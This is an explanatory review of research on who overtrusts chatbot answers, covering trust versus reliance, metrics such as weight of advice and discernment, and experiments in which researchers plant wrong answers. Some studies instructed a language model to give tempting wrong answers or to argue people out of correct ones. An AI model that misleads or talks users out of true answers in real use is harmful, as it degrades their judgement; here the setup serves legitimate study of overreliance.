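# Does cognitive ability or AI literacy protect against overtrusting chatbot answers?

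## What does it mean to overtrust a chatbot, and how is it measured?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and use them to compose replies. Many replies are correct, but some are false, and the false ones are usually as fluent as the true ones. A person overtrusts a chatbot when they treat its answers as more dependable than they are, and the clearest sign of this is accepting a wrong answer.

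Some people overtrust chatbots much more often than others, and psychologists and computer scientists have looked for what protects the rest. The candidates include reasoning ability, a liking for effortful thought, education, skill with numbers, professional expertise and knowledge of how AI works. Which of them matters is important because schools and employers can teach people about AI, but nobody knows how to give people raw reasoning ability. The research is also easy to misread, because a person can accept fewer wrong answers by accepting fewer answers overall.

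### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a chatbot is dependable, which people can report on a questionnaire, while reliance is what they do with its answers. Someone short of time may copy an answer from a system they don't think much of, and someone who professes great faith in AI may still look up the dose of a medicine. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats overreliance as a behaviour, whatever the person says about AI. Its example is a programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

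What people say about their trust in or reliance on an AI system only partly predicts how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in what they did. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system when they should. A study that finds lower trust among well-educated people, for example, does not by itself show that they make fewer mistakes.

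Overreliance on a chatbot means accepting an answer that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Under-reliance gets less attention, but a patient who rejects correct advice can be harmed as much as one who follows bad advice.

Two related terms are common in this literature. Automation bias, a term that predates chatbots by decades, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, or to miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the newer term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI answer as one's own without evaluating it. They contrast it with using a calculator or a satellite navigator, where a person hands over a limited task but keeps thinking about the rest. Cognitive surrender is harder to establish than overreliance because it is a claim about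 what happens in someone's head. A person who studies a wrong answer carefully and is fooled by it gives the same final response as a person who never read past the first line.

### The traits that might protect people

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning rather than by drawing on accumulated knowledge. Psychologists measure it with timed tests. Shaw and Nave, for instance, gave participants two minutes to answer 13 questions.

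Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check a tempting first answer. The standard test uses puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind first is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Solving the puzzle takes a little arithmetic and a willingness to doubt the first answer, so the score reflects both an ability and a habit, which researchers have trouble separating.

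Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Researchers measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements about themselves. A typical one, which appears in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), is "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Need for cognition has more to do with how often people make an effort to think than with how well they do when they try, which is what an intelligence test measures. Someone can therefore love hard problems and be bad at them, or be very good at them and still prefer to let a chatbot solve them.

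Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, proportions and probabilities. A test might ask how many people in 1,000 will fall ill if the risk is 2%. Education usually means years of schooling or highest qualification. These are easy to record but hard to interpret because they reflect a mix of ability, knowledge and family background.

AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and evaluate them. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, an experimental plan by Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, uses a definition from Duri Long and Brian Magerko (2020), who described a set of competencies for evaluating AI critically, working with it and using it as a tool at home and at work. For systems that generate text and images, Zhang and Magerko (2025), in *Generative AI Literacy*, describe literacy as the ability to use them effectively, critically and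 responsibly. If literacy includes evaluating AI output well, as these definitions suggest, then literate people resist wrong answers by definition. The empirical question is whether people who score higher on literacy tests or self-ratings also resist wrong answers more often.

### Planting the errors

To observe overreliance, researchers have to know which answers are wrong while participants do not, so researchers usually plant the errors.

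Shaw and Nave, for example, put an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside a survey with seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball kind. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short rationale in both cases. Participants chose whether to consult the assistant and whether to follow it, and they typed in the final answer themselves. In the first experiment, a separate group had no assistant and served as a baseline. Because chance decided which puzzles got a wrong answer, a difference in accuracy between those puzzles and the rest must come from the assistant rather than the puzzles.

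Because asking the assistant was optional, a protective trait could work in this design by leading people to consult it less or by helping them catch its errors when they did. Only people who asked could follow or override its answers, so the follow rate covers a self-selected group, and Shaw and Nave report it separately from accuracy across all the puzzles.

In a more common design, people answer a question, hear from an advisor, and may then revise their answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, with the person answering as the "judge". In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer before they saw the advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, adapted the design to conversation. Their participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability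 and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first of the four experiments, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular option. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct option every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in some experiments but not in others, so the researchers could see whether people need outside feedback to notice that an advisor is unreliable.

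Researchers use the confidence ratings to measure calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who claims to be 90% sure is right nine times in ten. The ratings can also show that someone became more confident after accepting a wrong answer, which a count of accepted errors would miss.

Researchers need to record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice to tell whether someone who agrees with the AI followed it or already knew the answer. But few people answer a question themselves before asking a chatbot. People who have already committed to an answer may rely on the AI less than people who haven't, so this design could understate overreliance in ordinary use. The evidence on expertise is also limited, since 20 of those 22 experiments recruited lay people or online crowd workers.

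### Scoring what people do

The simplest score is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. A better one is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Neither score accounts for whether the AI was right, so *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adds two measures that do. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

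Suppose a person disagrees with the AI on 60 two-option questions. The AI is right on 40 of them, and the person switches to its answer on 28, for a relative AI reliance of 70%. The AI is wrong on the other 20, and the person keeps their own answer on 12, for a relative self-reliance of 60%. The switch fraction is 36 out of 60, or 60%, but you can't tell from that figure alone that eight of the switches were mistakes.

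When the answers are numbers, such as the population of a city, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who first guesses 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that they ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it entirely. A few people overshoot the advice or move away from it, which gives values above 1 or below 0, and researchers often trim these. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined. Whether a high weight is good depends on the quality of the advice, so the useful comparison is between the weights people give to good and bad advice.

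Scoring is less precise for most chatbot answers, which are neither numbers nor a choice between two options. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measures how closely a person's text resembles the AI's. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, programmers write some code, see a suggestion from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and revise their work, and the weight of advice is calculated from the similarity of the texts. Similarity detects copying reasonably well but doesn't show whether the copied part was faulty. Ibrahim and colleagues argue more broadly that accept-or-reject measures suit chatbots badly, because people converse over many turns, accept only part of an answer, and often ask about matters with no agreed right answer. Their criticism is fair, and it means that the strongest evidence on who overtrusts chatbots concerns questions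 with one correct answer, which are only part of what people use chatbots for.

Studies usually report results about traits as odds ratios per standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. On a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, a person one standard deviation above the average outscores about 84% of people. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If people of average ability follow 80% of wrong answers, their odds of following one are 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.5 per standard deviation halves those odds for each standard deviation of ability, so people one standard deviation above the average have odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and people two above have even odds, or 50%. An odds ratio of 0.5 therefore seems like a larger effect than the same change in percentage points. A ratio of 1 means no difference,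 and when the margin of error around a ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

### Why overreliance alone misleads

Suppose group A accepts 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while group B accepts 65% of the right ones and 35% of the wrong ones. The two groups are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discernment, the share of right answers they accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept, is 30 percentage points in both cases. A study that counted only accepted wrong answers would make group B look far better, even though group B's acceptance rate for right answers is also 25 percentage points lower.

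Misinformation researchers have faced the same problem. A lesson that makes readers doubt false headlines may also make them doubt true ones, and a test that uses only false headlines would miss this. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend measuring how well people distinguish true content from false, which requires showing them both.

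*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested the effect of adding explanations to AI advice. The explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but did not detectably improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that some remedies reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, including "cognitive forcing", interface features that push people to think before they accept advice.

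Discernment is also an imperfect measure, because high discernment may reflect knowledge of the subject rather than skill at judging AI. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will accept "Canberra" and reject "Sydney" without considering whether chatbots are reliable. This hardly matters for the person's own protection, but it matters a great deal for teaching discernment, because a lesson about how language models work won't teach the subject knowledge needed to recognize a wrong answer.

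Instead of subtracting one rate from the other, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. It counts accepting right advice as a "hit" and accepting wrong advice as a "false alarm". From the two rates it derives one number for the ability to tell right advice from wrong and another for the general inclination to accept advice. In the first number, differences near 0% and 100% count for more, because each further point is harder to gain there. Group A therefore scores higher, at about 1.03 against 0.77 for group B, although their discernment in percentage points is the same. On either measure, group B's lower overreliance is no evidence of better judgement.

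Counting accepted errors can classify sensible behavior as overreliance. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time on questions its user knows nothing about. The user can do no better than to accept every answer, including the wrong ones, but the usual definition calls this overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard. It defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and compares this with the probability for an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. A person over-relies only if they side with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. The framework then splits any accuracy the person loses into a part that comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom, and a part that comes from siding with it on the wrong occasions.

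This definition is better in principle, but it is hard to apply because it requires estimating how likely the person and the AI each are to be right, given what the person can see. Most experiments on ability or literacy just count how many of the AI's errors people accept. Those counts are still informative if they are reported alongside how often people accept right answers.

### When scepticism pays

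Whether a doubter ends up with more correct answers than a believer depends on the chatbot, and a short calculation shows how. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right. A person who accepts everything is right with probability *p*. Now take a person who checks, and who accepts a share *a* of the right answers and rejects a share *r* of the wrong ones. After rejecting an answer they must find their own, and they succeed with probability *c*. The checker can end up right in three ways: by accepting a right answer, by rejecting a right answer and then finding it again alone, or by rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one. Their accuracy is

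*p·a* + *p·*(1 − *a*)*·c* + (1 − *p*)*·r·c*

Subtract *p*, the accuracy of blanket acceptance, and checking turns out to pay only if

(1 − *p*)*·r·c* > *p·*(1 − *a*)*·*(1 − *c*)

The left side represents the errors that the checker catches and repairs, and the right side represents the good answers that it discards and fails to replace.

Suppose a person checking a chatbot's answers accepts 80% of the right ones, rejects half of the wrong ones, and finds the right answer alone half the time after rejecting one. If the chatbot is right half the time, correcting its wrong answers adds 12.5 percentage points of accuracy and rejecting its right ones loses 5, so the person ends up 7.5 points more accurate than someone who accepts every answer. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the gain shrinks to 1.25 points because there are few errors to catch, and the loss grows to 9.5, so the person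 ends up 8.25 points less accurate than someone who accepts every answer. Under these assumptions, checking improves accuracy only if the chatbot is right less than about 71% of the time.

The same formula settles which of the two imaginary groups is better off, again if people who reject an answer find the right one half the time:

| Chatbot is right | Accuracy if people accept everything | Accuracy of group A | Accuracy of group B |
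|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 87.5% | 77.5% |

Group B's wariness helps when the chatbot is less accurate than the people are on their own and hurts when it is more accurate. The same is true of the warier of any two groups with equal discernment in percentage points. Berger and colleagues conclude much the same from their own model, in which taking more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. They also tested the model on about 41,000 decisions, in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time, but when people disagreed with it and it was correct, they adopted its advice in only 34% of cases. Most of those systems were not chatbots, but the result illustrates that people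 can also doubt AI too much.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and ignores the effort of checking. It also assumes that people working alone do equally well on the questions the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Questions the AI gets wrong may well be hard for people too, which would make the gain from checking smaller. On two-option questions, such as those of Jones and colleagues, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other option, so it always corrects a wrong answer and always replaces a right one with a wrong one. For the checker described above, the break-even point stays at 71%, but both the gains and the losses double.

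The result depends most on *c*, the chance of finding the right answer after rejecting the chatbot's. If *c* rises from 50% to 90%, as it might for a person with a good reference book or a colleague to ask, checking a chatbot that is right 95% of the time goes from a loss of 8.25 points to a gain of about a third of a point. This dependence tends to be hard to see in experiments because researchers plant far more errors than a good chatbot would make. Shaw and Nave's assistant, for example, was wrong about half the time. At that rate almost any doubt improves accuracy, so a trait that only makes people reject more answers can look like one that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

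## How often do people accept wrong chatbot answers, and why are the answers convincing?

In experiments, people accept most of the wrong answers that chatbots give them. Shaw and Nave's participants followed their assistant's wrong answers about 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would have preferred to give no answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in which the AI was wrong on almost every question and anyone could decline to answer.

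### An assistant that was almost always wrong

All five experiments used the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write such details down, so a language model trained on text is likely to invent them. The researchers chose StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which invented details on nearly every question. In experiment 1a the model answered live, but it failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. In the other four experiments, participants saw one of three recorded answers from the model to each question, chosen at random.

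Participants chose whether to see the AI's answer, except in experiment 4, where it appeared automatically. They then typed their own answer. The researchers counted a blank, an "I don't know" or random typing as declining to answer. Comparison groups had no AI. In experiments 2 to 4, half of the participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining.

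| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
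| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When AI was available, hardly anyone said "I don't know", and people got fewer questions right. With no money at stake, they answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with AI, averaged over experiments 2 to 4. If people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have given as many right answers as those without it, plus a lot of wrong ones. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that some people must therefore have given up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for the AI's wrong one.

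The groups with AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%, about what people would get by copying the AI's answers. Two of the 18 recorded answers were partly right. One described the football uniform as white with blue trim, when it is white and red, and the other described a turtle as green all over, when only its body is green. The researchers accepted "white" and "green" as correct, so someone who copied every answer could expect to score up to about 11%.

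In experiment 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People without AI got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence matched their accuracy on average, while people with AI got 10% right. Low ratings from people who declined to answer may explain some of the difference in confidence, but not much. Even if all of those ratings had been zero, the average without AI would be only about 36 for the questions people did answer.

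Having money at stake raised the accuracy of people with AI by only five to eight percentage points in each experiment. They also declined to answer more often in experiments 3 and 4, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, but there was no detectable effect in experiment 2, where the researchers explained the rule only once. In experiment 3, people with money at stake consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. In experiment 4, everyone saw the AI's answer, but money still doubled the share of right answers, so some people must have overridden the AI. The researchers did not record whether these people looked the answer up elsewhere. Probably few did, because money made no difference to accuracy in the group without AI, who could have looked up answers just as easily.

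In experiment 3, people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents each over the six questions, while people without it lost about three cents. They would have lost nothing by leaving every question blank, but the payment rule favours answering whenever a person is more than 50% sure. In experiment 2, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so the losses seem to come from believing the answers rather than from reckless gambling.

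### Why people believe the answers

One of the six questions was which animal is on the bow of the pirates' ship in the Asterix films. The correct answer is a sea monster or a griffin, but the three recorded answers were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. Each came with some supporting detail, such as the claim that a crocodile suited the Egyptian setting of one of the films. None of the 18 recorded answers expressed any uncertainty. Each participant saw at most one of the three animals, so they couldn't notice that the answers conflicted.

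People usually give advice too little weight. In the older research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people move only about a third of the way towards an advisor's opinion. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' own study seem to have moved nearly all the way to the AI's answer. Two likely reasons are that they knew little about the films in the study and that, unlike participants in most experiments on advice, they did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

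The researchers suggest three other explanations, which their experiments cannot separate. People may trust AI, they may feel that answering is less risky when an answer is already there, or a fluent reply may remove the feeling of uncertainty that would otherwise make them pause. Knowing which is right would be useful because someone who trusts AI too much might benefit from learning how language models fail, but that knowledge may do little for someone who never feels unsure. Tone may also contribute. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even when it is wrong.

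Omissions are harder still to notice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, participants planned events such as a dinner party and a camping trip, and could ask for a plan written by GPT-4, from which the researchers had removed one key step. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans than people who did not, but they checked the AI's text too superficially and missed important information, despite a $10 prize for the most complete plan for each event and an on-screen warning that AI systems make mistakes. In a second experiment, 300 people were randomly assigned to receive advice or not, and receiving it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

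### Who checks, and whether it helps

People outside experiments can look an answer up, and in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded whether they do. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the chatbot's answers, chosen at random, were wrong, and the other three were right. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button for a Google search or visit any other website. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

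Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did: 82 people opened web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, 63 opened none, and only 54 did so for some of the questions. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking only in certain cases, typically when an answer sounded wrong. But in the logs, people were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, so the wrong answers evidently did not sound much worse.

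Trust was the best predictor of whether people checked answers, and those who said they trusted chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere. Self-rated chatbot literacy, measured by asking people how familiar they were with seven terms such as "token" and "hallucination", did not detectably predict checking.

People who opened more web pages were no more accurate, possibly because of how the study was designed. The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The researchers counted bottlenose dolphins as correct, based on a 2001 study, but the answer on many web pages is Asian elephants, which passed the test in 2006. The chatbot's answer was elephants, so a person who searched could easily find a page with the same answer. Since most participants were looking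 for agreement between sources, that page might have satisfied them.

People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right, but the same person did no better on the questions where they used these tools more. People who seek a second AI opinion may simply be better at such questions or more careful in general.

The participants were not helpless. Allowing for other differences, their odds of agreeing with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. Because they saw both right and wrong answers, it is also possible to see which attitudes went with better judgement and which with general distrust:

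| One standard deviation more of | Odds ratio for a right final answer when the chatbot was right | Odds ratio when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Self-rated familiarity with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Self-rated chatbot literacy | 0.9 (no detectable effect) | 1.5 |

Trusting the chatbot helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Believing that a question was too hard for the chatbot had the opposite effect, and it hurt more on right answers than it helped on wrong ones. Only chatbot literacy helped people with wrong answers without detectably hurting them on right ones.

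In Yazan and colleagues' study, people with higher chatbot literacy were not detectably less likely to choose the wrong option that the chatbot had proposed. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that chatbot literacy protects people against overreliance. Each question had four options, so a person could reject the chatbot's answer and still be wrong. More literate people may have been better at finding the right option after a rejection, without rejecting wrong answers much more often. The sample of 199 people is too small to settle this.

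It probably also overstates how often people check. Most people who began the survey quit at the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the browser extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them.

### Four steps that protect people

To avoid accepting a wrong answer, a person usually has to feel some doubt, decide to check, spot the error and be willing to override the chatbot. Different traits could matter at each step.

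Cognitive reflection, the tendency to question answers that come easily, should help people doubt chatbot answers. AI literacy could help too, because someone who knows that false answers can be as fluent as true ones has a reason to be suspicious of both. The evidence above suggests that people often lack this doubt. They were 76% confident in answers that were nearly all wrong, and were no more likely to check when the chatbot had made a mistake.

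Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, should matter most when people decide whether to check an answer, because checking takes effort. Low trust also makes checking more likely, as seen in the browser logs.

Ability and knowledge should help mainly with spotting the error. Fluid intelligence helps with a faulty argument, numeracy with an implausible percentage, and professional expertise with a wrong dose or a misquoted law. Education may contribute a little to all of these. A vague sense of knowing the subject does not seem to help, since people who felt more familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong. But few of them felt very familiar with any of the topics (ratings averaged about two out of seven), so this result is weak evidence about experts.

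To reject an answer they suspect is wrong, people must trust their own judgement over the chatbot's. Self-confidence should help, and expertise may provide it. Yazan and colleagues found that confident people were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, but people rated their confidence after answering, so it may have been a result of successful checking rather than its cause. Motivation also matters. In experiment 4 of Marcoccia and colleagues, a financial incentive led more people to override an answer they could not avoid seeing.

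Being weak at one step limits how much skill at the others can help. Suppose a person doubts half of the wrong answers they see, checks half of those, spots the error in 80% of the checks, and overrides the chatbot 80% of the time after spotting an error. They avoid 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 16%, of the wrong answers. If they spotted the error in every check, this would rise only to 20%. If they doubted every wrong answer instead, it would rise to 32%. A very able person who seldom doubts a chatbot may therefore accept nearly as many wrong answers as anyone else. Real people don't always go through the steps in order. A pharmacist may see at once that a dose is wrong, and so doubt the answer, check it and spot the error all at the same time.

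Doubt also leads people to reject more right answers along with the wrong ones, unless they can tell them apart by checking. People who thought the questions were too hard for the chatbot seem to have rejected more of both.

### Are the planted errors realistic?

One objection to these experiments is that nobody would keep using a chatbot that was wrong half the time, let alone nearly always. Marcoccia and colleagues made the AI unreliable on purpose. They argue that because its answers were usually wrong, people who deferred to it cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But participants had little way of knowing how unreliable this model was. Someone who has found chatbots to be right about most things could reasonably expect one to be right about a film.

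Better models would have served participants fairly well. In July 2026 the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same six questions. All three failed the question about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they did much better on the rest. About 13 of their 18 replies (72%) matched the study's list of acceptable answers, so an average confidence of 76% would have been about right for those models. Guo and colleagues use a stricter definition of overreliance, which compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. By that definition, much of the deference in these experiments may not count as overreliance.

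Yazan and colleagues had trouble finding questions that chatbots answered wrongly. They had planned to draw on a public collection in which users compare two chatbots' answers, taking only questions where users had rated both answers as bad. By the time of the study, newer models could answer most of these correctly. The researchers kept one question and wrote the other five themselves, looking for subjects on which published sources conflict.

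The fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore doesn't show how chatbots affect people's accuracy in general. If the chatbot had usually been right, copying it would have raised participants' scores, and fewer "I don't know" answers would have been an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right.

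It is less clear whether people would accept a larger or smaller share of wrong answers if these were rare. They might well accept a larger share. Research on older kinds of automation, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, found that people scrutinise a system less as they trust it more, and they will trust a chatbot a lot if it is nearly always right. Its remaining errors may also be harder to spot if they occur mostly where sources are scarce or contradictory. On the other hand, people often ask chatbots about their own work and lives, where they know more than they do about the turtle in an animated film, and where a mistake has worse consequences than losing ten cents.

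People did not become noticeably warier during the experiments, despite the chatbots' frequent errors. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people were about as likely to agree with the chatbot on later questions as on earlier ones, and whether its first answer was right made no detectable difference. But six questions may be too few to learn that a chatbot is unreliable, especially if people can't tell which answers were wrong.

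Experiments with realistic error rates would have to be very large. Yazan and colleagues collected 597 responses to wrong answers from 199 people. If the chatbot had been wrong only 5% of the time, they would have needed about 2,000 people to collect as many. Long-term studies of ordinary use could avoid this problem, but the researchers would have to work out which of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

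When a chatbot makes fewer errors, people will accept fewer errors in total, even if they accept a larger share of them. If a chatbot is wrong half the time and a person accepts 80% of its wrong answers, they accept 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and the person accepts 95% of its wrong answers, they accept about five.

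## Do people who reason well or enjoy thinking resist wrong answers?

The most direct evidence that some people resist a chatbot's errors better than others comes from three experiments by Shaw and Nave. People with higher fluid intelligence, and to a lesser extent people who enjoy thinking, were less likely to end up with the chatbot's wrong answers. But the experiments used reasoning puzzles, and someone who can solve a puzzle can see that an answer is wrong without being especially sceptical of AI.

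### How wrong advice changed people's answers

Altogether, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball kind, which the researchers had reworded so that people who knew the famous versions could not recall the answers. In the first experiment, 359 people did the puzzles in a university laboratory and were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not. The 121 people without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one.

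These figures include puzzles on which people never consulted the assistant. They consulted it on slightly more than half. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their discernment was only about 13 percentage points.

The assistant still helped people more than it hurt them. People who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles across its right and wrong answers, five points more than people working alone. Right answers raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by only 14, partly because people would have missed more than half of the puzzles on their own. Average confidence rose more than accuracy, from 65% to 77%. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not detectably less confident.

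The follow rate of 79.8% makes wrong advice look more damaging than it was. The assistant's wrong answer to each puzzle was the tempting one, which many people would have given anyway. Someone who was already going to answer "ten cents" counts as having followed the assistant if it gave the same answer. If the people who asked were as good at the puzzles as everyone else, they would have solved about 46 in 100 alone and missed the other 54. After wrong advice they solved at most 20, because they overrode it only 20% of the time. If so, wrong advice reduced right answers by at least 26 per 100 consultations.

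The results for right advice fit this assumption. If the assistant made no difference on puzzles where people didn't consult it, its right answers must have raised accuracy by about 46 points on puzzles where they did. That would raise a group's accuracy from 46% to 92%, almost exactly the rate at which people followed right advice.

So wrong advice made people fail more than half of the puzzles they could otherwise have solved. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that four out of five people gave up their own judgement.

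### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second and third experiments, everyone could use the assistant on all but one of the puzzles. About half of the 485 participants in the second experiment had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, which had 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right.

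| Experiment | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discernment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles. On the one puzzle they did alone, accuracy was 32.6% with the limit and 46.9% without it. The limit also seems to have reduced discernment, but that difference could be due to chance.

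Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people overrode wrong advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%. These people did not become more distrustful in general, because they also followed slightly more of the right advice. It is less clear that they became better at judging the assistant, because they also became better at the puzzles. Working alone, they solved 64.2%, compared with 42.4% for people without payment or feedback. When the assistant was wrong, they solved 45.5%, compared with 30.7%. Wrong advice therefore lowered the motivated group's score by 19 percentage points and the other group's by 12. That difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that motivation made wrong advice less harmful.

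The third experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more. Marcoccia and colleagues found that money alone raised accuracy by only five to eight points among people with AI. Jones and colleagues, who paid nothing for accuracy, found that feedback had a large effect. In their third experiment, an advisor that had been wrong in four conversations in a row tried to talk people out of a correct answer they were confident about. It succeeded 48% of the time when people had received no feedback, but only 21% when they had learned the correct answer after each conversation. Few people get feedback like this when they use a chatbot at work or at home.

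### Intelligence, enjoyment of thinking and trust

After the puzzles, Shaw and Nave's participants took the two-minute test of fluid intelligence and filled in short questionnaires about need for cognition and trust in AI. In the first experiment, scores on these measures were nearly unrelated, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.18. People who reasoned well were therefore not much more or less likely than others to enjoy thinking, so it makes sense to look at the traits separately.

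In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking more, consulted the assistant less often. Each additional standard deviation in need for cognition was associated with 35% lower odds of consulting it, and each additional standard deviation in trust in AI with 64% higher odds. Fluid intelligence had no clear effect.

The second experiment gives less support for the idea that people who enjoy thinking avoid the assistant. Shaw and Nave report a highly significant difference in need for cognition between people who used the assistant at least twice and those who used it once or never. But the test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom, which should be fewer than the number of people, and there were only 485 people. The analysis seems to have counted each person several times, once for each puzzle, which makes the evidence look much stronger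 than it is. In another analysis of who used the assistant often, the effect of need for cognition was in the same direction but could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.10). Frequent users and the others had nearly the same average fluid intelligence scores (6.12 and 6.16 out of 13).

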